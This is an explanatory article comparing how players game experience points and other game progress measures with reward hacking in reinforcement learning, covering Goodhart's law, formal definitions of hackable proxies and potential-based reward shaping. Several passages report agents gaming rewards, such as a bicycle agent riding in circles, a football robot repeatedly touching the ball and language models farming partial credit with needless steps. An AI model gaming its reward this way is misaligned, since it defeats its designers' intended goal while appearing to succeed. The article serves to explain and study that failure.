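# How experience points and other progress measures get gamed, and what this shows about reward hacking in AI

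## What are experience points, and what do they stand in for?

Experience points (XP) are points that a game awards for set activities, such as defeating a monster or finishing a quest. When the player has collected enough, the character rises to a new level, or rank. Each new level usually makes the character stronger, with more health or a new spell, and often opens parts of the game that were too dangerous before. A game's progression system is the set of rules that turns activity into points, levels and unlocked abilities. XP began in tabletop role-playing games, in which each player speaks for an invented character and a referee describes the world. Most computer role-playing games have since adopted it.

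A swordfighter in an online game starts at level 1 and needs 1,000 XP to reach level 2. Killing a wolf gives 10 XP, and escorting a merchant through the forest gives 300. The designers expect a newcomer to escort a few merchants, kill the wolves that get in the way, learn the controls and see some of the forest. But killing 100 wolves also gives 1,000 XP. A player who does this is grinding, which means repeating a task for its reward, whether or not the designers intended the repetition. If new wolves appear at a den every minute and the player camps beside it to kill them, the player is also farming, which means repeatedly harvesting a source of points or goods that renews itself. An exploit is a use of the rules, or of a bug, that gives far more reward than the designers meant it to. For example, a merchant might give the escort reward again each time the player reopens the conversation.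 Boosting means gaining levels through the strength of a far more powerful helper. A level 50 friend might kill a giant while the beginner stands at the back and collects a share of the XP. The swordfighter has the same health and attacks at level 2 whichever route the player took, so the level doesn't show what the player did or learned on the way.

The intended goal is what the designer of a game or a training task wants to happen, in this case what the designers hoped for from those first hours of play. XP is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. It is used here because a computer can easily count dead wolves but can't easily measure understanding. An optimiser is any person or process that searches for ways to raise a number, such as the player at the wolf den.

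### How gold became experience

Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson published Dungeons & Dragons, the first commercial role-playing game, in 1974. *From the Basement to the Basic Set* (Mona, 2007) traces its descent from tabletop wargames, in which a player commanded whole units of soldiers. In Arneson's earlier game about the dungeons under Blackmoor Castle, each player instead had a single character, who grew more able over time. According to *XP Started as One of D&D's Breakthrough Ideas*, an essay on the blog DMDavid, early Blackmoor characters earned one point for each hit point (a unit of health) of the monsters they killed. Players rarely saw the tally; Arneson told them when they had gone up a level.

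Gygax kept the points but changed how characters earned them. In an example from the 1974 rulebook *Men and Magic*, an eighth-level wizard defeats a seventh-level troll and takes the 7,000 gold pieces it was guarding. The gold brings 7,000 XP, at one point per coin, and the troll brings 700, so the treasure supplies ten times as many points as the kill. Because the troll ranks below the wizard, the wizard receives only seven eighths of the 7,700 total, or 6,737.5 XP (the booklet mistakenly gives 6,037.5). A fighter needed 2,000 XP to reach second level, and the requirement doubled at each of the next five levels. The rules already limited gains by reducing awards for easy opposition, and Gygax and Arneson recommended that no single adventure raise a character by more than one level.

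Gygax acknowledged that gold didn't measure a character's skill. In the 1979 *Dungeon Masters Guide*, which 1eonline.info's *Experience* transcribes, he conceded that priests would more realistically gain experience from prayer and study, and fighters from weapons practice, but said such a game would be boring. He used gold to draw every kind of character into the dungeon, where the fun was. *The fun and realism of unrealistically awarding experience points for gold*, another post on DMDavid, records that when a player later told Gygax the XP system promoted treasure above everything else, he agreed.

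Awarding XP for gold gave players a reason to avoid fights. A new character could have a single hit point, so fighting was dangerous, and a party that tricked its way past the monsters still collected the XP for the gold. The Alexandrian, a blog on role-playing games, argues that this was intended, and that players were meant to treat combat as a risky means to an end. Parties also had a reason to go deeper into the dungeon, because treasure grew with depth, roughly in step with the XP that each new level required. A cautious group that stayed near the entrance advanced very slowly. As Mona points out, characters got no XP for dealing peacefully with the world, and the rules had little to offer players who wanted to do so.

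In *Greyhawk*, the 1975 supplement, Gygax and Robert Kuntz called the old award of 100 points per monster level "ridiculous" and cut the value of a monster with one hit die (the game's measure of toughness) from 100 XP to 10, to be split among the party. A beginning fighter could reach second level by killing twenty such monsters under the 1974 rule, but a lone fighter now had to kill two hundred. A party of ten had to kill two thousand for each member to reach second level. The Alexandrian attributes the change to players who had started to hunt monsters for XP instead of fearing them. That is plausible, but *Greyhawk* gives no reason beyond calling the old award "ridiculous".

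The second edition, published in 1989, stopped awarding XP for gold, or at least made it optional. Referees could still award XP for finishing an adventure or reaching a goal, but they had to make up the amounts, while every monster had a printed XP value. The DMDavid essay says that referees and published adventures mostly fell back on the printed values, but a reader commented that almost all of that edition's published adventures did reward story goals. Both claims rely on players' memories rather than a count of what groups did. Still, designers now treat it as common knowledge that XP awards influence what players do. The rules of Level Up, a recent variant of the game, warn referees on a5e.tools that awarding XP assigns value to particular tasks, and that most players will adapt if only combat earns XP.

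### One number, several meanings

The historian Jon Peterson wrote in *Playing at the World* that "if Dungeons & Dragons has an object of play, it is progression" (quoted in the blog post *Stratified progression, yesterday and today*, 2019). Peterson reads XP for fighting as a model of practice, in which characters get better at fighting the more they fight. On that reading, XP stands for skill. Gygax had a similar idea in 1979, when he described XP as merely an indicator of growing proficiency, but he also told the referee to grade each character from 1 to 4 after every adventure on how well it had played its part. The average grade set how many weeks the character had to train before a new level took effect. A fighter who hung back from combat could have enough points for the next level and still need a month of training.

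XP for treasure stands for accomplishment, regardless of the skill involved. Other designers have used levels to mark progress through a story. Mike Mearls, who led work on Dungeons & Dragons in the 2010s, thought that counting XP suited open-ended games in which players choose their own goals. He complained that in an adventure with a plot, designers had to insert the "correct" number of fights just to bring the characters to the right level for the next chapter. Many groups now skip the counting and raise everyone a level at a turning point in the story. Some do so partly out of fairness to people who miss a session, because giving XP only to those present also rewards attendance. Some games award XP for each session played. *Facets of character improvement rules* raises the possibility that their designers thought play itself worth encouraging, though most never explained their reasons.

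A designer may want several of these things at once. In an online game, level 20 might be meant to show that a player fights well, has seen the first half of the story, has made an honest effort and has kept coming back for months. Those qualities often go together, so one number can serve for all of them, but a player can fight well without having played for months, or the reverse. The company may care most that players keep coming back. Smithsonian magazine's *How Dungeons & Dragons Sparked a Revolution* describes levelling up as a key strategy for keeping players at the screen, one also used in the ranks and badges of hotel and credit-card loyalty schemes. Whether a week at the wolf den defeats the purpose of XP therefore depends on which purpose the designers had.

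### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists ran into the same problem around the time *Greyhawk* appeared. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote about attempts to manage the economy through the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A regularity here is a relation between two quantities, such as the money supply and the amount people spend. It may hold for years while nobody interferes. But when a central bank restricts the money supply to change spending, banks and borrowers find other ways to do the same business, and the relation weakens.

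The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 paper about audits of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a number is used in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with seeing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently, and considers some forms of it unavoidable.

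Levels in a game fit Goodhart's version well. If players paid no attention to XP, the owner of a level 20 character would usually have more practice than the owner of a level 5 character, and a stranger could judge skill from the level fairly well. Once level 20 opens the best dungeons, some players look for ways to reach it without the practice. The stranger may then see the same level on a veteran's character and on that of a beginner who took a shortcut. Goodhart's "tend to" is important because the law describes what usually happens to a measure under pressure, and a level can lose some of its value as a sign of skill without losing all of it.

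### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, and its situation changes. The reward function, a rule written by the task's designer, then assigns a number to what the agent did. This number is called the reward, but the method doesn't require the agent to enjoy it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers over thousands or millions of attempts, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training raises the total reward over the long run, so an agent can learn to take a small loss now for a larger gain later.

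*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, explains training by reward with the example of a cleaning robot that has to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative reward for breaking the mug. If it were rewarded only for getting the mug to the sink, a robot that began by moving at random might never receive a reward to learn from. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards so that an agent can learn a task whose final reward is rare. Experience points for killing wolves do something similar for a beginner who is a long way from the dragon at the end of the story.

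Suppose the owner wants a clean house with everything in its place, but the reward function counts visible clutter. A robot that pushes the mess under tables and into the wrong cupboards can score as well as one that tidies up, and may do so sooner. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The robot has not malfunctioned. Training raised the reward that the designer specified, which did not include where things belong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, carry the same risk because developers also use reinforcement learning to teach them mathematics and programming.

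The resemblance to the wolf den suggests that parts of one field correspond to parts of the other. A patch, in the last row, is a change that a game's designers make to its rules or software after release. The pairs are a hypothesis and may fail in places. For example, a player usually has some idea of what the designers intended, while an agent that learns from reward alone has only the reward values.

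| In a game | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| The game's designer | The task's designer |
| Intended goal: learning to fight, seeing the forest | Intended goal: a clean house with everything in its place |
| XP | Reward |
| The rules that award XP | The reward function |
| The player | The learning agent |
| The player's way of playing | The policy |
| Exploits, and farming that the designers did not want | Reward hacking |
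| A patch | A revised reward function |

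## How do players exploit a progression system?

Players exploit progression systems in four main ways. They harvest a source that renews itself, repeat an action that carries no risk, rely on a stronger character, or collect rewards while barely playing. Designers usually had a sensible reason for the rules that players exploit. Soren Johnson, a designer on the Civilization series of strategy games, wrote in Game Developer's *Water Finds a Crack* (2011) that his team had a saying, "water finds a crack", meaning that players will repeatedly use any hole they can find in a design. Johnson thought that designers often don't understand their own games until thousands of people have played them and compared notes online.

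### Sources that renew themselves

In Civilization 3, the player runs an empire whose cities need production, counted in hammers, to make buildings and armies. Cutting down a forest gives the nearest city 10 hammers, and a technology discovered later in the game lets workers replant forests. Both rules are reasonable, since clearing land yields timber and an advanced society can plant trees. Together they give an endless supply of hammers, because a player can station a worker on every tile of the empire to plant a forest, chop it down and plant it again. This practice became known as "lumberjacking". Johnson called the work mind-numbing and said it killed the fun for people who wanted to play as well as they could. The designers presumably meant the hammers as a one-off gain from clearing a piece of land, though he doesn't say so.

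A more famous farm appeared in Destiny, an online shooting game that the studio Bungie released on 9 September 2014. Past level 20, characters could advance only by finding better equipment. Within two weeks, crowds of high-level players were standing on a hillside and firing into a cave full of weak monsters.

*The Loot Cave* (Matthew Gallant, 2014) explains why the cave yielded so much loot. Each monster came back six seconds after it died, unless a player was nearby. The game checked how close players were but not whether they could see the spot, and the hills opposite the cave gave a clear view from a safe distance. The monsters ignored gunfire as they ran to the hilltop where they were meant to fight, so players with long-range rifles could shoot them at the mouth of the cave. Any monster, however weak, could drop "legendary" weapons and armour.

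If a monster escaped and ran out of sight, one fewer came back inside the cave. A single player could hardly keep up, so the farm needed at least two strong players concentrating their fire. Gallant thought Bungie could hardly have foreseen a tactic that relied on the unspoken cooperation of strangers. He also blamed the missions that high-level players were skipping. These gave out little equipment, and some rewarded players with reputation with one of the game's factions, which is less exciting than a new weapon.

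In its notes to players, Bungie praised the social side of the cave, such as herding a team into line and rushing to grab the loot, but wrote that "shooting at a black hole for hours on end isn't our dream". It wanted players to spend time in shared spaces as one part of a larger game. Bungie's *Hot Fix* (2014), released on 25 September, raised the minimum wait before a monster could return to the cave from six seconds to 40. The update also lengthened the wait at caves in four other areas, and Bungie promised more equipment for completing missions.

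Players soon found other places to farm, according to Gallant. He warned that Bungie might empty the landscape of monsters if it kept lengthening the waits, and that much of the world would be useless to anyone past level 20 if weak monsters stopped dropping legendary gear. He preferred the plan to make missions more rewarding.

### Repetition without risk

Morrowind, a 2002 role-playing game in the Elder Scrolls series, raises each of a character's skills through use. Running improves Athletics and jumping improves Acrobatics. This is closer to real practice than awarding XP for gold, and it should make a character's abilities reflect how the player has played. But the game credits running even when the character goes nowhere, so players could raise Athletics by running into a wall for hours. They could also raise Acrobatics by jumping in place. Johnson says many players couldn't stop themselves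 from doing this, although he gives no count.

A later Elder Scrolls game, Skyrim, had a similar weakness in its smithing skill, which improves as a character makes weapons and armour. Players made iron daggers in bulk, with no intention of using them, because each takes only one iron ingot. Update 1.5 made smithing gains take account of the item's value, according to the notes in Valve's *Product Update* (2012). On UESP's *Skyrim talk:Smithing*, a discussion page of a fan encyclopaedia, a player calculated that five ingots make either five daggers worth 50 gold in total or one suit of iron armour worth 125. Since gains now depended mainly on value, armour was the better use of the metal.

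The patch brought the skill closer to what the designers seem to have wanted, because valuable items generally need better materials and a better smith. But a player could still stand at the forge making piece after piece of armour that nobody would wear, and the calculation on the discussion page showed how to do it efficiently.

### Borrowed strength

In World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, characters in a group share the XP from the monsters they kill. The designers wanted friends and strangers to play together, but they also foresaw boosting. Blizzard (2018), the game's developer, said that since the game's earliest days it had limited the XP of characters grouped with much higher-level ones.

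The limit reduced the XP from each kill, but boosted characters got their kills much faster. Blizzard Watch (2018), a news site for players, gave the example of a level 60 character taking a level 16 character through the Deadmines, a dungeon for beginners, where the monsters died so quickly that the reduction hardly mattered. If the beginner gets a fifth of the normal XP per kill but the kills come ten times as fast, an hour in the dungeon brings twice the normal XP, and the beginner learns almost nothing about fighting.

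Blizzard has also had trouble with small groups of skilled players. It once set dungeon XP assuming parties of five, and some smaller parties found what it called "extreme leveling tactics". It responded by giving each player the same XP regardless of party size. Blizzard said in the announcement that it wanted dungeons to be a valid alternative to quests and other sources of XP, without overshadowing them.

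Boosting also became a business, with veterans charging gold to take beginners through dungeons. Blizzard complained, in a statement included in Warcraft Tavern's *Adjustments to Dungeon Creature Behavior and Group XP*, that advertisements for boosts were drowning out ordinary conversation in the game's chat channels and that much of the gold ended up on sale for real money, which the rules forbid. In 2026 it introduced a stricter rule on new servers for Burning Crusade, a re-release of an early expansion, requiring players to take part in combat to earn XP in dungeons. Its statement, reproduced by Wowhead, said that many players were entering dungeons and "participating in no meaningful gameplay", often while one party member did everything. Blizzard has had to adjust such rules more than once, and in November 2026 it loosened one in World of Warcraft: Forever a day after introducing it,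 according to Output Lag (2026).

PC Gamer's *WoW's Burning Crusade Classic servers are removing the time-honoured tradition* pointed out that Blizzard sells its own boost to level 58. The magazine accepted that official boosts are meant to protect players from shady sellers. But a player who buys a level gets no more practice than one whom a veteran carries through a dungeon, so Blizzard can't object to boosting only because boosted players skip the learning. In its statements, Blizzard puts more weight on the damage to the game's economy and to other players' enjoyment.

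### Rewards for being present

Valve's team shooting game Team Fortress 2 at first gave players new weapons for completing achievements, which are set feats such as winning in a particular way. Some players joined servers that existed only for grinding achievements. In May 2009 Valve switched to a system that tracked playing time and gave players a chance to find items at regular intervals. Valve didn't want players to have to do "weird things" to get new weapons, as PC Invasion reported, and it liked that people who played a lot would receive more.

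Players could fake playing time more easily than they could complete achievements. Some used idling programs, which made them appear to be on a server when they weren't playing. In September 2009 Valve took items away from the players it had caught. Fletcher, in *Virtuous Team Fortress 2 players earn halos*, reported Valve's estimate that about 4.5% of players were affected. Everyone else received a halo to wear as a hat. Valve later made items arrive more often and more regularly, and introduced a cap. Kotaku reported that Valve hoped these changes would discourage people from standing around waiting for items.

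The idling continued, and in July 2013 Valve stopped giving items to anyone who wasn't actively playing. PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2 makes work for idle hands with item drop update* described this as a pause. In its announcement, *An Active Solution to an Idle Threat*, Valve said that one of the original goals had been to reward people for spending time with the game, and that the change would help ensure they weren't just leaving their computers on. To count as active, a player had to meet several conditions, including being on a server with Valve's anti-cheating protection and responding to notices of new items.

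Valve started rewarding time played to address the grinding of achievements, and within four months it was punishing people for faking that time. In 2013 it began requiring players to respond to a notice, but a response is only a sign that somebody is at the keyboard, not that they are trying to win the match.

### Why players choose boring methods

Many of these methods are dull, and the people who use them often say so. Johnson argues that players use them anyway because many can't help treating a game as a puzzle about efficiency. They look for the most reward at the least risk, and "given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game". Designers usually attach larger rewards to greater risks, but when one way of playing gives small, steady rewards for almost no risk, players will drift towards it even though it takes longer. Johnson argues that they undervalue that time.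 The easy rewards feel good at first, but the hours needed gradually make the game less enjoyable. Players who know a trick also find it hard to play without it because they can't forget it.

Civilization 3 shows that players will exploit a progression system even when the reward is small. An empire that produces 20 units of research a turn will discover Writing, which requires 100 units, in five turns. An empire that produces 21 a turn also needs five turns, and the game discards the extra 5 units. To avoid this waste, players adjusted their tax rates whenever a discovery was close. Food and hammers worked the same way, so a careful player would visit every city every turn to rearrange its citizens. In games against other people, anyone who didn't do this fell behind. The designers didn't want people to play this way, so in Civilization 4 they carried the surplus over to the next project.

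Players of the series also found that many tiny cities beat a few large ones. Every city works its home tile without needing a citizen, plus one more tile for each citizen. A hundred citizens work 105 tiles in five cities of 20, but 150 tiles in fifty cities of two. The strategy made the hardest difficulty levels easy but left the player with dozens of cities to manage. Johnson says that people who used it knew they were breaking the game and often couldn't stop. His main objection to such strategies is that they take away choice, since every other way of playing is then plainly worse. Civilization 4 ended this one by giving each city a maintenance cost that rose with the total number of cities.

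Johnson begins his column with a passage from *A Theory of Fun* by Raph Koster, another game designer, who wrote that "fun is a process and routine is its destination". In Koster's view, people enjoy a game while they are still learning its patterns and get bored once they have mastered them. But they also want to advance, so a clever player who sees a shorter path will take it instead of playing as the designers intended. Such players try to make the game as predictable as possible, which lowers the risk of failure but also removes whatever was left to learn. Koster compares this to people seeking secure jobs and sensible shoes.

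Koster is more pessimistic than Johnson. If players turn every game into a routine because that is how learning works, a designer who removes one exploit only delays the boredom. Johnson blames faults in particular rules, and his changes to Civilization 4 suggest that designers can fix some of them permanently. Both men argue from long experience of making games and give no figures for how many players behave this way. Their claims fit the crowds at the Destiny cave better than they fit Team Fortress 2, where Valve estimated that more than nine in ten players had not used an idling program.

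### Is grinding gaming at all?

Some people like repetition. The critic Phil Hartup compared the players who farmed the Destiny cave to battery hens. In *At what point does a video game become a grindingly menial job?*, Hartup (2014) accepted that grinding is part of many games but thought that farming turns a game into busywork. He also admitted that a person can get comfortable with a game and tend it like a houseplant, and that not every game has to be a challenge. Johnson's worry about lost fun doesn't apply to such players, but their levels are no better a guide to skill than those of other players who farm.

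Designers sometimes put an apparent exploit into a game on purpose. In Super Mario Bros., a player can repeatedly bounce on a turtle shell against a staircase to collect extra lives. Shigeru Miyamoto, who led the game's design, said in an interview reported in The Escapist's *Miyamoto Reveals Super Mario Bros. Development Secrets* that his team had coded the game to allow this and tested how hard it should be. He added that players turned out to be much better at keeping the trick going than the team had expected. Johnson considers it a good exploit because players must master a small feat of timing to earn the lives they need to see the rest of the game.

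Another defence of grinding is that effort gives a level its value. After Blizzard began selling a jump to level 90 in World of Warcraft, the game developer Ken Williamson argued in *The Slow Seduction of Gameplay* (2014) that players value a high level less when it takes less work to reach. This explains why many players resent boosters and paid shortcuts more than they resent patient grinders. But the effort behind a level doesn't make it a good measure of skill, since a person can work for a long time without getting better at anything. Hartup had made this complaint about games that reward time spent more than challenges overcome.

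A game company may also want players to grind. *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) borrows the term "dark pattern" from critics of websites that trick their users. The paper applies it to features that a game's creators use deliberately to give players a bad experience, against the players' interests and probably without their consent. Its examples include grinding that exists only to make a game last longer. It suggests asking whether players can tell in advance how much time a game will need, and whether they are likely to feel afterwards that they wasted it. Young or new players may find the time especially hard to judge.

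Competition adds to the pressure to keep playing. In Call of Duty 4, players who had spent longer in the game unlocked better weapons, so newcomers had to put in the hours or fight at a disadvantage. The makers of Battlefield 3 later sold items that let players skip the wait. The designers of a game like this want players to put in the hours, so a player who repeats a task isn't gaming the progression system, and if anyone is taking advantage, it is the company.

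Other researchers have objected to the label. Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020), in *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"*, say that the idea contradicts itself. Its definition depends on what designers intend and what players agree to, but Zagal and colleagues call features such as grinding dark in themselves. Deterding and colleagues add that Zagal's group offers no evidence about what players mind, so the label rests on that group's personal taste. Dupont and Malliet (2021) urge caution because the materials players collect by grinding have value in the game and can sometimes be exchanged for real money.

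These objections show that repetition isn't always a trick. One player may enjoy killing a hundred wolves while another is trapped by it, and Zagal and colleagues themselves say that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent. But a studio can still want hours of play for its own reasons. Byers, Gibbs and Nansen (2026), in *From Quarters Per Minute to Daily Quests and Seasons*, studied how developers design for time, including the systems and metrics that "collect and target player time". When a company measures success by time in the game, a player who stays online all night farming experience points raises that measure as well as the character's level.

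### Telling an exploit from intended repetition

Team Fortress Wiki's *Exploits* defines an exploit as a bug or unintended feature that a player deliberately and knowingly uses to gain an advantage. The word "knowingly" is a problem because what the player knows doesn't change the effect on the progress measure. One Morrowind player may run into a wall as a clever trick, and another because a friend said that was how to train. Their Athletics skill rises by the same amount, and is an equally poor measure of how far either character has travelled.

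Repeating an activity to gain progress is an exploit if the designers would have changed the rule after watching a player do it before release and seeing how much the player gained. If they would have left the rule alone, the repetition is intended, however dull it may be. The test includes the size of the gain because designers often approve of an activity and are surprised only by how much players get from it.

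Bungie was happy for players to shoot monsters in a public place, but it cut the cave's rate of rewards within weeks, so the cave was an exploit. The designers of Call of Duty 4 intended its unlocks, even for players who hated them. Miyamoto's team also intended the shell trick in Super Mario Bros., though they might have made it harder if they had known how long people could keep it up. Running into a wall in Morrowind was probably an exploit, but that is a guess about what its designers would have said. A later patch is useful evidence that something was an exploit, but it isn't proof, because companies also change rules they once wanted. They also leave some exploits alone because fixing them would cost too much.

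An exploit isn't always worth removing. Johnson suggests asking whether it crowds out every other way of playing or gives people a fun alternative, and whether it leads to an endless grind or a quick shortcut for those who need help. His team learned this caution while working on Civilization 3, where players who lost a battle would reload a saved game and fight again until they won. The designers changed the saved files so that a replayed battle always ended the same way. Some players were glad to be free of the temptation, but many missed the old trick, and a few thought the game was cheating them. The team made the change optional.

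## Why can a repeatable loop pay better than real progress?

Players crowded around the Destiny cave because it gave them equipment faster than the missions did. An invented game shows how this can happen. One quest sends the player over a mountain pass to rescue a blacksmith. It takes 40 minutes, gives 6,000 XP, and can be completed only once per character. Beside the road is a camp of ten goblins worth 100 XP each, and the whole camp comes back every five minutes. A player who spends the same 40 minutes clearing the camp each time it returns earns 8,000 XP.

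Risk widens the gap. If the player dies at the end of one rescue in five and gets nothing for that attempt, each attempt is worth 4,800 XP on average, or 7,200 XP an hour. The goblins are too weak to pose any such risk.

| Version of the game | Quest, XP per hour | Camp, XP per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| The player fails one rescue in five | 7,200 | 12,000 |
| Each goblin pays 50 XP | 9,000 | 6,000 |
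| The goblins return every ten minutes | 9,000 | 6,000 |

Halving the XP for a goblin or doubling the wait makes the quest the better choice, even for a player who fails one rescue in five. The two activities earn XP at the same rate when a goblin is worth 75 XP, so the designers created the farm by overvaluing goblins by only a third. They could easily have missed this. If they timed beginners who needed ten minutes to clear the camp, they would have measured 6,000 XP an hour and thought the camp harmless. A few levels later, the same character clears it in under five minutes and earns XP twice as fast, but the walk over the pass still takes as long as before.

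The camp also has the advantage of never running out. Suppose the game has ten quests like the rescue, which together give 60,000 XP and take 6 hours 40 minutes. If each goblin gives 50 XP, a player who needs 100,000 XP for the next level will do the quests first, then get the other 40,000 XP at the camp in another 6 hours 40 minutes. Lowering the reward changes the order in which the player does things, but the player still spends half the time on goblins.

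### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two reward functions, the proxy and the true reward, which measures how well the agent achieves the intended goal. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its total true reward. The pair is hackable if the agent has two possible policies, π and π′, for which

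J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. In the invented game, the proxy is XP, and the intended goal might be to see the story, measured in chapters finished. In 40 minutes, a player can earn 6,000 XP and finish one chapter on the rescue quest, or earn 8,000 XP and finish no chapters at the camp. Switching from the quest to the camp raises XP and lowers story progress, so XP is hackable.

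Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher while leaving fewer rooms clean. If it gets a point for the attic alone, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. Giving one point for every room can also go wrong if the owner values the rooms differently. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, cleaning the first two earns more points than cleaning the kitchen, even though together they are worth only 2.5. The same problem arises with the goblins if the designers care more about the blacksmith than about any number of dead goblins.

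Safe proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose any policy, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. In the repaired game, where goblins give 50 XP, 40 minutes at the camp earns 4,000 XP, less than the quest's 6,000, and standing idle in town earns nothing. No switch between these three choices raises XP while lowering story progress. But a player could also toss a coin to choose between the quest and standing idle, which yields 3,000 XP and half a chapter on average. Switching from the coin toss to the camp raises XP by 1,000 and loses the half chapter, so the repaired XP rule is hackable too.

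Nobody who wants XP would toss that coin, and Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict". They chose it because an agent passes through many imperfect policies during training, and researchers can't predict which ones. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful, unhackable proxy always exists.

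*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this notion of unhackability too restrictive and asks for a threshold that separates hacking from merely imperfect results. This led to a definition, stated in symbols in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that starts from a reference policy, such as the way people ordinarily play. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy. It is hackable if the policy that earns the most proxy reward achieves less true reward than the reference policy. Under the original rules, the best way to earn XP is to stay at the camp, where the player sees less of the story than an ordinary player would, so XP is hackable. With goblins at 50 XP, the quest earns the most XP in the 40 minutes, so XP is not hackable. This definition is closer to what a designer wants to know, but the result depends on the choice of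 reference policy. It also considers only the best policy for the proxy, which players or agents may not find.

### Bicycles and footballs

The designers could avoid the problem by giving no XP for goblins, but a beginner might then earn nothing for hours. Reward shaping spares learning agents a similar wait by giving them small rewards along the way. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to training an animal by feeding it for approaching a lever instead of waiting for it to press the lever by accident. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent has to work out which of its many actions led to it. Small rewards make this easier, but the agent can also farm them instead of finishing the task.

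Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward when it headed towards the goal and losing none on the way back.

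In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes how a football-playing robot can fail in a similar way. Its designers want it to score goals, and since it can't score without the ball, they add a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. Parr says that designers could try to balance the two rewards, but that this is hard. One reason, as with the goblin camp, is that although a touch may be worth only a hundredth of a goal, the robot can touch the ball hundreds of times in a match.

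Researchers who train language models to reason still run into this problem when they reward individual steps of a solution as well as the final answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that such rewards led models to write nonsense or unnecessary steps, and reduced the problem partly by bounding the total reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) says that models often try to "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its reward function gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.3 when a model loops without reaching one.

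### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of places with a goal at the far end. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal, so going forward one place and back loses 2 points. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move, the round trip gains 1 point, and an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than the goal gives. Subtracting 3 points for every backward move fixes this. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before, and an agent heading for the goal still gets a bonus at each step.

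The general form of this remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number called its potential, written Φ. A state's potential is a rough estimate of how promising it is, such as how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

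Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 points counts as 9 after a wait of one step and 8.1 after two. If γ is 1, waiting doesn't reduce the reward.

An agent that moves from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and s₃ gets three bonuses. The middle column of the table shows the value of each bonus when the agent gets it. The right-hand column discounts each value back to the start so that they can be added up, multiplying the second bonus by γ and the third by γ².

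| Move | Bonus | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

In the right-hand column, the first row adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second row adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. The same cancellation happens over any number of steps T, as *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows, so the total is

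γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

This is a telescoping sum, so the total depends on where the agent started, where it finished and how many steps it took, but not on the route. If γ is 1 and the agent returns to where it started, the first and last potentials are equal, so the total for the loop is zero.

To apply this to the goblins, the designers would keep the 6,000 XP for the rescue as an ordinary reward and turn the XP for kills into a bonus of this form. If γ is 1 and the camp's potential is 100 times the number of dead goblins, clearing the camp raises the potential from 0 to 1,000 and earns the player 1,000 XP. When the goblins come back, the potential falls to 0 and the player loses 1,000 XP. An hour of farming now earns nothing, while the quest still earns 9,000 XP an hour. A player who logged off just before the goblins returned would keep the last 1,000 XP, so the game would also have to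 take back any remaining bonus at the end of the session.

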